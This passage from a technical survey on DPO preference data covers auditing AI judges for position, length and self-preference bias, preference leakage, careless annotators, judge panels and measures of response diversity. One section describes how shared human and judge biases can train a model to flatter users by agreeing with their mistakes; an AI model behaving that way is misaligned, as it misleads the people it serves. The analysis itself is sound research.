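A more useful figure is the number of labels that plain DPO would need to do as well on the same test. For most models, it would need between 1,000 and 2,500 labels to match the probe's 500. It would need somewhere between 2,000 and 6,000 to match SPA's 480, but that range also reflects the benefit of new responses and extra training, and both the labels and the scores came from GPT-4. The figure for RLTHF is unknown, because Xu and colleagues didn't train DPO on increasing numbers of human labels alone.

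## Audits of AI judges and of the models trained on them

A developer can test a judge for bias before training on its labels. Usually, the developer changes a detail that shouldn't affect the judge's choice, such as the order of the responses, and counts how often the choice changes. The developer can also compare the judge's labels with human labels, although people have faults too, some of which judges share.

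### Changing one thing at a time

To measure position bias, the developer runs the judge on each pair of responses twice, once in each order. Suppose the judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 55% when it comes second. In log-odds, these are 1.39 and 0.20. If coming first adds a fixed amount to a response's log-odds, the average, 0.79, is the judge's preference for A with the effect of order removed, which corresponds to 69%. Half the difference, 0.59, is the position bias. If the judge returned only a letter, it would pick A both times, and the developer would not detect the bias.

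Position bias does little harm if the developer randomises the order of the responses. DPO never receives the order as input, so the model can't learn to prefer the first response. If the judge ignores the content of 20% of pairs and picks the first response, those labels are random, which has the same effect as flipping 10% of all labels at random. But if a script always puts one model's responses first, the same bias will make the trained model write more like that model. Averaging the judge's probabilities from both orders removes most of the bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

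To test for length bias, the developer pads one response with restatements and checks whether the judge becomes more likely to choose it. Longer responses often contain more useful material, so a judge's preference for them is weak evidence of bias without this test. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report that the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs in a public judge-labelled dataset built for the small model OLMo 2 1B, with a median difference of 64 characters. This mild tilt could come from judge bias, better content, or both. People should label some of the padded pairs too, because if they dislike padding, a judge whose choices padding doesn't affect is also biased.

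Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that favours its own response over another model's may be right. The audit therefore needs pairs on which people have already chosen. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, used human-labelled pairs from several public benchmarks to test GPT-4 on a close relative of self-preference. One response in each pair came from a "student" of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, meaning a model trained on text from GPT-4 or a related model. Their measure is

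$$\frac{\text{judge picks student, people picked other}}{\text{people picked other}} - \frac{\text{judge picks other, people picked student}}{\text{people picked student}}$$

where each term is a number of pairs. It is zero when the judge errs equally often in both directions. GPT-4 scored 17.8 percentage points in favour of its students. Adding an instruction to the prompt did not help (18.3), and neither did paraphrasing the responses (18.7). Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 15.6. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from adjusting the judge's scores afterwards with the help of a held-out set of examples. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that measuring a bias and subtracting it works better than asking the judge to avoid it.

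There is less evidence on whether GPT-4 prefers its own text. Li and colleagues compared the AlpacaEval 2 ranking, which a version of GPT-4 judges, with the LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ranking, which uses people's votes. AlpacaEval 2 placed that version of GPT-4 one rank higher than people did, and placed three Vicuna models 1.33 ranks higher on average. The difference between these figures means very little, because the first covers one model and the second covers three.

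### Agreement with people depends on the task

In the experiments described so far, agreement rates ranged from 47% for Qwen 3 14B on Anthropic's dialogue data to 93% for Qwen2.5-VL on one set of image pairs. These rates depend at least as much on the task as on the judge's ability.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for an especially difficult task, picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points and for which a researcher felt strongly confident in the preference after discussion, which leaves 92 pairs.

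The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match 77%. They based this estimate on the two researchers who had discussed the same proposals separately, so it isn't just the result of people persuading each other. On the 50 pairs where a single researcher from the other discussion had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

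With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both were near the top of general agentic benchmarks. Baig and colleagues caution that the benchmark is too small to show much about which models are better, but doing well on other tasks evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with experts on this one.

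The models may have judged the proposals by slightly different criteria from the researchers. When both proposals answered the same prompt, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

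The human figure also depends heavily on the selection of pairs. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. It rose to 68% for strongly held preferences after discussion, and requiring a minimum score gap raised it to 77%. A developer who collected one quick expert label per pair and kept them all would have human labels hardly more reproducible than the judge's.

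An agreement rate can look good even when the judge fails at what the developer needs it for. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge matched 72.2% of one author's safety-risk labels, but giving every item the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The judge disagreed with the author on all 11 items the author had marked as risky. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero. The judge had also seen a description of the expected behaviour for each item, so it would probably do worse in normal use. These labels put single items into categories and came from one person, so the figures don't apply to preference pairs. But the same problem arises with preference pairs if, for example, 95% of them are harmless and the developer mainly wants the judge to recognise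 dangerous responses.

An audit's results also apply only to the kind of pairs it used. Du and colleagues point out that a judge's errors can cancel out on one set of pairs and not on another. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer 15 percentage points more often than people do on requests for advice, and 15 points less often on coding questions. On an audit with equal numbers of both, its average length bias is zero. On a training set that is 80% advice, the bias is $0.8 \times 15 - 0.2 \times 15 = 9$ points. Even a model trained on the balanced set could learn both errors separately, because it can distinguish requests for advice from coding questions.

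### Whether a judge's tastes survive training

A trained model can learn a judge's preferences and then score well when the same judge, or a related one, evaluates it. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. The experiment used no human labels.

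The leakage score measures how much better a student does under its own teacher than under the other student's teacher. For student $i$, let $W_{ii}$ be its win rate when its own teacher judges and $W_{ij}$ its win rate when teacher $j$ does. The student's relative advantage is

$$\frac{W_{ii} - \tfrac12(W_{ii}+W_{ij})}{\tfrac12(W_{ii}+W_{ij})}$$

and the leakage score is the average of this for the two students. If two equally good students each win 60% of the time under their own teacher and 40% under the other one, the score is 20%.

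For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% over the two benchmarks. If the students were equally matched, each would win about 62% of comparisons under one judge and 38% under the other. Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other ways of learning from the teachers.

| How the student learned from the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
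| Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on the teacher's labels | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's responses in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The DPO row is the most relevant to mixed preference labels. Its students first learned from human-written examples, and the teacher then only chose between two responses to each prompt. The teacher's labels still passed some of its taste to the student, but far less than its text did. For equally matched students, a score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47%. This is one experiment with one pair of teachers. Its AlpacaEval 2 score of 2.7% is also barely above the 2.3% on the same benchmark for Qwen students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, a pair of teachers that showed almost no leakage overall. The evidence for leakage through DPO labels therefore comes mainly from Arena-Hard.

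The model can pick up length bias in the same way, as in the SPA experiment with Llama 3 8B, where most of the gain disappeared after adjustment for length.

Li and colleagues also tested mixtures in which the teacher's responses made up 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the fine-tuning data. Leakage grew with the teacher's share, with no threshold below which it disappeared. In one version humans wrote the rest of the data, but they wrote responses, not preference labels. The theory of pooled labels predicts a similar gradual effect for DPO, because each judge label moves the average a little closer to the judge's preferences.

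Using a different judge for evaluation helps only if it is not closely related to the teacher. The leakage score was 8.9% when the evaluators were other models from the teachers' series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they were more distantly related. Leakage also passed through an intermediate model. When a Mistral model trained on a teacher's responses wrote the training data for a new Mistral student, the score was still around 20%. A GPT-4o judge can therefore favour a model trained on data that GPT-4o did not write.

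However, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly favoured their own students over each other's, with average scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two student models. Perhaps the two judges prefer similar responses. If so, using Llama 3.3 to score a model trained on GPT-4o's labels would not reveal the bias, even though different companies made the two judges.

Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues used another model to rewrite the students' responses without their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had nearly the same effect. However, one model produced all the rewritten text, which may have made the responses more alike in other ways too. The judges don't seem to recognise their own students' responses. GPT-4o picked its student's response from a pair 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.3 did so 29.8% of the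 time, low enough to suggest that it could tell the responses apart but usually attributed the wrong one to its student.

### When the bias comes from the models that wrote the responses

A preference dataset can be biased even if its labels are correct. Suppose a large model and a small model each answer every prompt, and the large model's response is always better. If the large model also uses more bullet points, the trained model can learn to prefer bullet points without learning anything about quality.

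This matters for delta learning, a shortcut that Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. The developer takes two models from the same family and always labels the larger one's response as the winner, so no judge is needed. Geng and colleagues argued that the difference in quality is enough for the trained model to improve, and reported results comparable to those from judge labels.

Curci and colleagues tested the limits of this idea. For any feature that a response either has or lacks, let $p_c$ be the fraction of the larger model's responses that have it, and $p_r$ the fraction for the smaller model. Guessing the winner from this feature alone is correct with probability

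$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

assuming that the two models write independently. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, they predict the winner 75% of the time. More prompts of the same kind don't change this.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of the OLMo dataset but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. They trained several small models with DPO and tested them mainly on mathematics, coding and instruction-following, where a program can check the answers without relying on a judge's taste. The original data, with responses from many models and labels from a judge, raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Yet across the models tested, those trained on single pairs were much better at telling winners from losers, with ranking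 accuracy about 27% higher than on the original data. They had apparently learned an easy way to recognise the winner that didn't improve their own answers.

Length was one such clue for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, where the larger model's response was longer in 82% of the pairs. But for the two pairs of OLMo models, it was longer less than half the time, and training still went badly. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, in responses to grade-school mathematics problems. It ranked the winning response above the losing one 83% of the time for one of the OLMo pairs, and every time for another pair of models.

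They then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, and used benchmark scores to decide which model's response to label as preferred. The average gain over the starting model rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B. It rose slightly for a third model and not at all for Mistral-7B. A varied pool of models helps, but the original judge-labelled data did even better.

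The study doesn't show how much of the remaining difference is due to the judge, because it lacks a condition in which a judge compares responses from a single pair of models. The formula suggests that a judge would help there. If the judge picks the larger model's response 80% of the time and isn't influenced by bullet points, bullet points predict the winner in $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) \times 0.5 = 65\%$ of pairs instead of 75%. A judge that favours bullet points would raise that figure. Using more models to write the responses doesn't remove this bias, since the judge can reward bullet points whichever model used them.

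In a mixed dataset, this bias is easy to mistake for the judge's own bias unless people and the judge label the same pairs. None of this rules out delta learning. Curci and colleagues report that the developers of OLMo 3 used it alongside judge labels and found that each added something the other lacked.

### Careless and inconsistent people

Human labels are the standard for all these audits, but people get tired, misread responses and sometimes click at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who reads a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If people prefer a response with probability $g$, the annotator picks it with probability

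$$\eta\, g + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

With $\eta$ at 0.8, a 70% preference appears as 66%. This is label noise with a flip rate of 10%.

Careless labels also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose the judge agrees with careful annotators on 80% of pairs. If annotators label a fifth of the pairs at random, the agreement rate falls to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 74\%$. Using careless labels to correct the judge causes a similar problem, because the correction moves the training target to what the annotators picked. In the earlier example of a 70% preference, a perfect correction would give 66% instead of 70%.

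Careless annotators are hard to find because preference pairs have no correct answer to check against. The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Suppose everyone, including the expert, prefers the first response 70% of the time. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. Telling them apart would take roughly 4,000 double-labelled pairs. On three real datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal inspector would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator. They conclude that this is impractical for annotators who each label about 1,000 pairs a week.

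Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice without telling them. If a careful annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on only 80% of pairs repeats it 86% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 60 repeated pairs. But the check detects only carelessness. An annotator who always picks the longer response would pass, as would an AI judge that always returns the same answer to the same prompt.

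Discussion can catch other mistakes. In the TASTE study, some disagreements disappeared once a researcher noticed that they had misread a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work, which careful reading would not settle. Discussion also takes a lot of time, so it suits a small audit set better than thousands of training labels.

### Preferences that people and judges share

Correction uses the difference between human and judge labels, so it can't remove a bias that both share. Suppose one response politely points out a user's mistake and another flatters the user by agreeing with it. The judge prefers the first response 20% of the time. Annotators prefer it 35% of the time, but would have preferred it 60% of the time if they had checked the facts. A perfect correction moves the target from 20% to 35%, so the model still learns to flatter. More human labels of the same kind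 would only make the 35% estimate more precise.

The agreement rate between an AI judge and human annotators does not reveal biases they share, because shared mistakes count as agreement. If a developer fine-tunes the judge to imitate the annotators, its agreement rate may rise as it learns their preference for flattering responses.

The developer can instead look at what the labels reward. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) learns readable descriptions of the preferences in a dataset. Similarly, *From Weights to Words* (2026) puts what preference models have inferred into plain language so that a person can edit it. Someone still has to decide which preferences are unwanted, because a preference for short answers might be a bias in one product but what users want in another.

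Developers can also run the judge's audits on human annotators. If annotators also choose padded responses more often than the originals, their labels cannot fully correct the judge's length bias. The developer then needs labels from people with more time or expertise, or a direct test of the response, such as running the code it contains.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges may be more accurate than a single unreliable judge. If three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on 78%. But if all three favour long responses, the panel can be worse than any of its members. For example, if each judge is right on only 30% of the pairs where people prefer the shorter response, again with independent mistakes, the majority is right on only 22% of those pairs.

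In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) built a panel of ten AI judges to predict the scores of 2,000 responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Each judge rated responses on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The scores to be predicted were a proxy for human ratings, supplied by a language model playing one of 14 personas, from a child to a professor. The table shows how much of the variation in these scores each method explained, with 1 being a perfect prediction.

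| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Learned combination, additive model | 0.575 |
| Learned combination, small neural network | 0.578 |

The best single judge is a weak baseline because it scored only one quality. A general judge that considered all ten might have done much better, but the study didn't include one. Much of the remaining error came from the personas' different tastes. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged the scores of all 14 personas for each response, the additive model explained 69.5% of the variation.

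They also distorted the judges' scores, for example by making every score too generous. The plain average lost up to 40% of its accuracy, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. This matters less for preference pairs, because the distortions kept each judge's ranking of the responses. A judge that was too generous to both responses would usually still pick the same winner. The test did not cover shared biases toward length or flattery, which do change the winner.

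The learned combinations also depended on the labels used to train them. Their accuracy held up fairly well when up to 30% of the personas scored with added random noise, but it fell much further when half of the personas had a systematic bias. The combinations needed 1,600 proxy labels for training, and nobody trained a language model on the results.

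## Measurements of response diversity

A judge can be as accurate as possible and still make a model trained on its labels repetitive. Suppose people prefer the first of two good styles 55% of the time. The judge that agrees with them most often always picks the first style, and a model trained on its labels learns to drop the second.

### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and among people

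In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a chat model five times for a joke about cars and got the same joke about a flat tyre each time, which shows a lack of variety within a prompt. Requests for jokes about drinking, the workplace and family life all produced versions of one joke about not trusting atoms because they "make up everything", which shows a lack of variety across prompts. A model with a different fixed joke for each topic would lack only the first kind of variety.

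Neither kind measures how many people's preferences the training data represents. A model could write ten very different stories that all appeal to the same readers, and a dataset could contain the choices of thousands of people who saw only similar responses.

### What each measure detects

| Measure | How it works | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Counts different sequences of, say, one to five words, relative to the number expected for that much text | Ten rewordings of one idea look varied |
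| Embedding distance | Turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between pairs | Different answers to one prompt share a topic and format, so they look alike |
| Effective number of answers | Groups responses by idea and finds how many equally common ideas would give the same spread | The result depends on how finely the groups are drawn |
| Spread of opinions | Counts contradictions between responses, or places responses on a scale of values | Contradictions can come from confusion as well as from a range of views |

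The effective number of ideas in a set of responses depends on the formula used. Suppose that eight of ten metaphors compare time to a river, one to a weaver and one to a thief. A simple count gives three ideas. The formula based on entropy, $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$, gives 1.9. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) starts from the collision probability $\sum p_i^2$, the chance that two responses match, whose inverse here is 1.5. The Vendi score applies the entropy approach to embeddings, so the responses don't have to be sorted into groups. It ranges from 1 when all responses are identical to the number of responses when all are unrelated.

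Measures of response diversity can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a base model's stories with those of its final reasoning version. The wording became more varied, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but the stories became more similar, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

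Embedding scores also need a sensible baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of these sets, the average similarity between responses exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts. Responses from different models were also similar, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82.

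In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same prompt will look similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for the shared prompt. Neither study collected responses from people, so it is hard to say how much repetition is too much.

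Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model sort 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of categories was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 without the responses that offered several metaphors.

### Why consistent labels narrow a model

Suppose the reference model uses two styles equally often, people favour the first 55% of the time, and the judge favours it 90% of the time. By the margin formula for pooled labels, the odds of the first style become $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$, where $q$ is the fraction of labels that favour it. The table gives entropy in bits, which is 1 when the model uses both styles equally and 0 when it uses only one.

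| Labels | First style, $\beta = 1$ | Entropy, $\beta = 1$ | First style, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 55% | 0.99 | 88% |
| 20% human, 80% judge | 83% | 0.66 | Almost 100% |
| Judge only | 90% | 0.47 | Almost 100% |

Training on the judge's labels makes the model's responses less varied because those labels nearly always favour the same style. Human labellers disagree more, which keeps the model producing the second style too, but a 20% human share preserves only some of that disagreement. The value of $\beta$ matters as much as the labels. Human labels alone at $\beta = 0.1$ reduce variety almost as much as judge labels do at $\beta = 1$. A developer who adds judge labels and lowers $\beta$ in the same run can't tell which change reduced the variety.

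Consistent labels do not necessarily reduce variety across prompts. If the judge always picks one style on half the prompts and another on the other half, the model will use one style per prompt and both styles overall.

Mixing human and AI-judged labels can increase the variety of a model's responses. If people prefer one of two styles 90% of the time and the judge prefers it 10% of the time, an equal mix of their labels trains the model to use each style half the time. The model's responses then have higher entropy than with either source alone, but match neither source's preferences. Labels chosen by coin toss would have the same effect, so higher diversity after mixing is not evidence alone that the labels are better.

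Some evidence suggests that one model's labels are more consistent than those of a varied population. In the panel experiment, Sprejer and colleagues found that the judges' average scores correlated at 0.89 with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores but only 0.62 with scores from a mixture of simulated personas. They attribute the difference to the consistency of a single model, but it could also arise because the judges share GPT-4's preferences.

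People disagree a lot about open-ended responses. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human labels for each of 500 response pairs, and in many pairs both responses had strong support. Scores from AI judges and reward models correlated less with people's average ratings where people disagreed more. Part of that drop may be statistical, since any scorer's correlation with people tends to fall when the responses are close in quality. Still, a judge's firm choice removes the most information on the pairs where people disagree most.

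### A taste for typical text

Human labels may narrow a model for another reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward as the true quality of a response plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the exact solution behind DPO gives

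$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When two jokes are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. If the reference model writes one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%, a $\gamma$ of 2 changes the split to 69% and 31%. The more typical answer becomes even more likely, and the effect grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

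To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They measured typicality with two large base models. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. Equally correct responses can still differ in other ways, though. Clearer writing, for example, might both raise the helpfulness rating and make the text more predictable.

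The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one of the base models. The researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so $\alpha$ has to be divided by the response length. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this gives a $\gamma$ of only 1.03 for two 200-token responses, which leaves the 60–40 split almost unchanged. For ten-token jokes, $\gamma$ would be about 1.6. Without the division, $\gamma$ would be 6.7 and the split would become 94–6. The data support a preference for typical text, but not the claim that it is a main cause of repetition in long responses.

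Zhang, Yu and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets with different kinds of labels and counted how often a base model assigned the preferred response the higher probability.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Range over five base models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | People | 51.6–56.4% | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% | 58.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% | 58.8% |
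| Skywork | People and models | 58.8–61.7% | 59.9% |

The paper presents all four datasets as evidence about human annotators, even UltraFeedback, which has AI-judged labels. The two human-labelled datasets differ more from each other than HelpSteer2 differs from UltraFeedback, so these results are no evidence that AI judges favour typical text more than people do. The responses also differ between datasets, so a fairer test would compare human and judge labels on the same pairs, which MultiPref would allow.

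### Before and after preference training

Kirk and colleagues' influential 2023 comparison found, as Skobelev and colleagues summarise it, that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of summaries, both within and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference for instruction-following.

Karouzos and colleagues measured response diversity after each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

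| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed 37% of the variety that Instruct still had and about 11% of what Think had. Both models learned from model-written responses, and neither set of DPO labels came from people. Think used about 200,000 delta-learning pairs, which need no judge. Instruct used about 260,000 pairs, which included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. The judge may not explain Instruct's larger loss, because the two models also differed in their fine-tuning and in how much variety they had left to lose. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

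Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone and found that some of the lost variety had consisted of wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the drop on one set of coding problems, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A falling diversity score can therefore be partly an improvement, especially when the base model makes many mistakes.

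The narrowing can be extreme on simple choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for a uniformly random choice, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. The gap between the top options was sometimes too large for any available setting of temperature, which controls sampling randomness, to overcome.

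Responses can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people on survey questions. For three of the models, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. On coding problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' answers were more varied than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning on more human answers moved the ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below. The models were trained on answers written by people rather than on preference labels, but a developer mixing labels could use the same comparison to decide whether a loss of variety matters.

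No published study appears to isolate the effect of the label mix on response diversity. Such a study would change only the human share of the labels, keep the prompts, response pairs, reference model and $\beta$ fixed, and measure diversity within and across prompts. For now, the claim that judge labels make a model more repetitive than human labels do is based mainly on the theory.

### Can synthetic pairs widen the data?

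Bennett, Padmanabhan and Weissberg (2025), in *Data-Augmented DPO*, a Stanford course project, make the opposing case that a human dataset covers only the prompts and responses its collectors happened to gather, and that models can cheaply fill the gaps. They trained a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback's GPT-4-labelled pairs, then trained it again with 657 synthetic pairs added. They had discarded synthetic responses that were too similar to each other.

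A reward model compared each version with Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on 500 prompts. The win rate rose from 64.8% to 65.6%, a difference of four prompts. Bennett and colleagues did not measure how varied the model's responses were, so the project provides almost no evidence on whether synthetic pairs increase response diversity.

Olmo 3 offers somewhat better support. Instruct was fine-tuned from Think's fine-tuned model, which had been trained on text from just two teacher models. This further fine-tuning, on data from several sources including three GPT models, recovered a median 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining an already narrowed model may explain some of the recovery, but the result at least shows that adding model-written text doesn't always reduce variety. However, Instruct was trained to imitate this text, and DPO on preference pairs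 then reduced the variety again.

### Whose preferences the data can represent

Human labels can express only preferences between the responses offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had curated three of the four responses to reflect different values on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

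People in every country spread widely over both scales. The researchers then collected responses to the same prompts from 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify them. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's average scores. When a model wrote four responses to one prompt, on average only 15% of these sets of four included a traditional response. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help.

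If four responses all express secular values, an annotator with traditional values still has to pick one. Even if humans label every pair, the model can't learn a preference that none of the pairs test. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried four ways of adapting models, including DPO, and all of them did poorly at learning such preferences from existing datasets.

Their remedy is to ask one model, in a single request, for four responses that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded response from 30% to 53%. Training on such sets from one model worked much better than training on independently sampled responses from 21 models. The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons. This dataset gives the strongest support for the idea that model-written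 text can make preference data more diverse, provided that models are prompted to write different responses and people label them.

The loss can also weaken minority preferences that the data does contain. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) found that DPO learned the choices of less-represented education groups less well than average. Their method replaces the fixed $\beta$ with a distribution learned during training, to allow for preferences of different strengths. On the PRISM dataset, this improved Pythia-2.8B's average fit across groups, with each group weighted equally, and changed the average over all comparisons little.

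But MixDPO doesn't use information about who supplied each label. Across many similar pairs, its best fit still matches the pooled preference, so a minority with the opposite preference remains outvoted.

### Ways to preserve variety

The simplest change is to keep the judge's probabilities instead of rounding them. Suppose a judge gives the first style a 60% chance of being better on every pair. If those probabilities are rounded, the judge's labels favour that style 100% of the time. If 20% of the labels come from people, who favour the style 55% of the time, the pooled preference for it is 91% with rounded labels and 59% with probabilities. At a $\beta$ of 1, entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.98 bits. This helps only if the judge's probabilities reflect real uncertainty. Ding and colleagues trained on such probabilities in their persona experiments, but they measured how well the model predicted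 choices, so the effect on variety remains untested.

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) note in *DPL* that GPT-4 rates the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. When both responses are good, their method drops the comparison and trains on only one of them, as a positive example. They use "diverse" to describe preferences that vary in strength, so better results with this method don't show that the model's responses became more varied.

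*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead changes how response pairs are chosen. From a pool of responses to one prompt, the method picks a rare, high-quality response as the winner and a common, low-quality one as the loser, so the model learns to favour rarity as well as quality. Compared with standard methods, this increased diversity by 45.6% for the attributes of invented personas and by 74.6% for stories, with similar win rates. On general instructions, diversity rose by 46.2% over DPO and the win rate by 2.4%. A developer can apply the method to a mixed dataset, but the selection requires quality scores for a whole pool of responses, which would be expensive to get from people.

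Higher diversity scores matter little if readers can't see the difference. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) tested whether the difference was noticeable for its own training method, DQO, using 18 prompts and four responses from each model. An AI judge rated DQO's responses as more varied than the baseline's on 16 of the prompts, and people agreed on most prompts. The check is small but useful because developers of such methods often rely on automatic scores alone.

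Prompting can recover diversity without retraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for five responses and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, it increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over asking for one response at a time and improved human ratings by 25.7%. The method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. It takes more computation than asking for a single response, and weaker models sometimes write worse responses this way.

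These results conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made when a model is used cannot restore the lost variety on their own. They found that turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore it, but they didn't test prompts that ask for a range of answers. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found that changing the prompt reliably increased embedding diversity. A trained model can apparently still produce many of the alternatives it no longer gives by default, so a developer should test it with both ordinary prompts and prompts that ask for a range of answers before concluding that the labels caused a permanent loss.

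## Large training datasets and pipelines

A developer with millions of preference pairs can afford human labels on only a small fraction of them. In the largest open dataset described here, human labels mostly guide and check the AI judges. In two well-known open DPO pipelines, humans label none of the pairs.

### An early comparison of human and AI feedback

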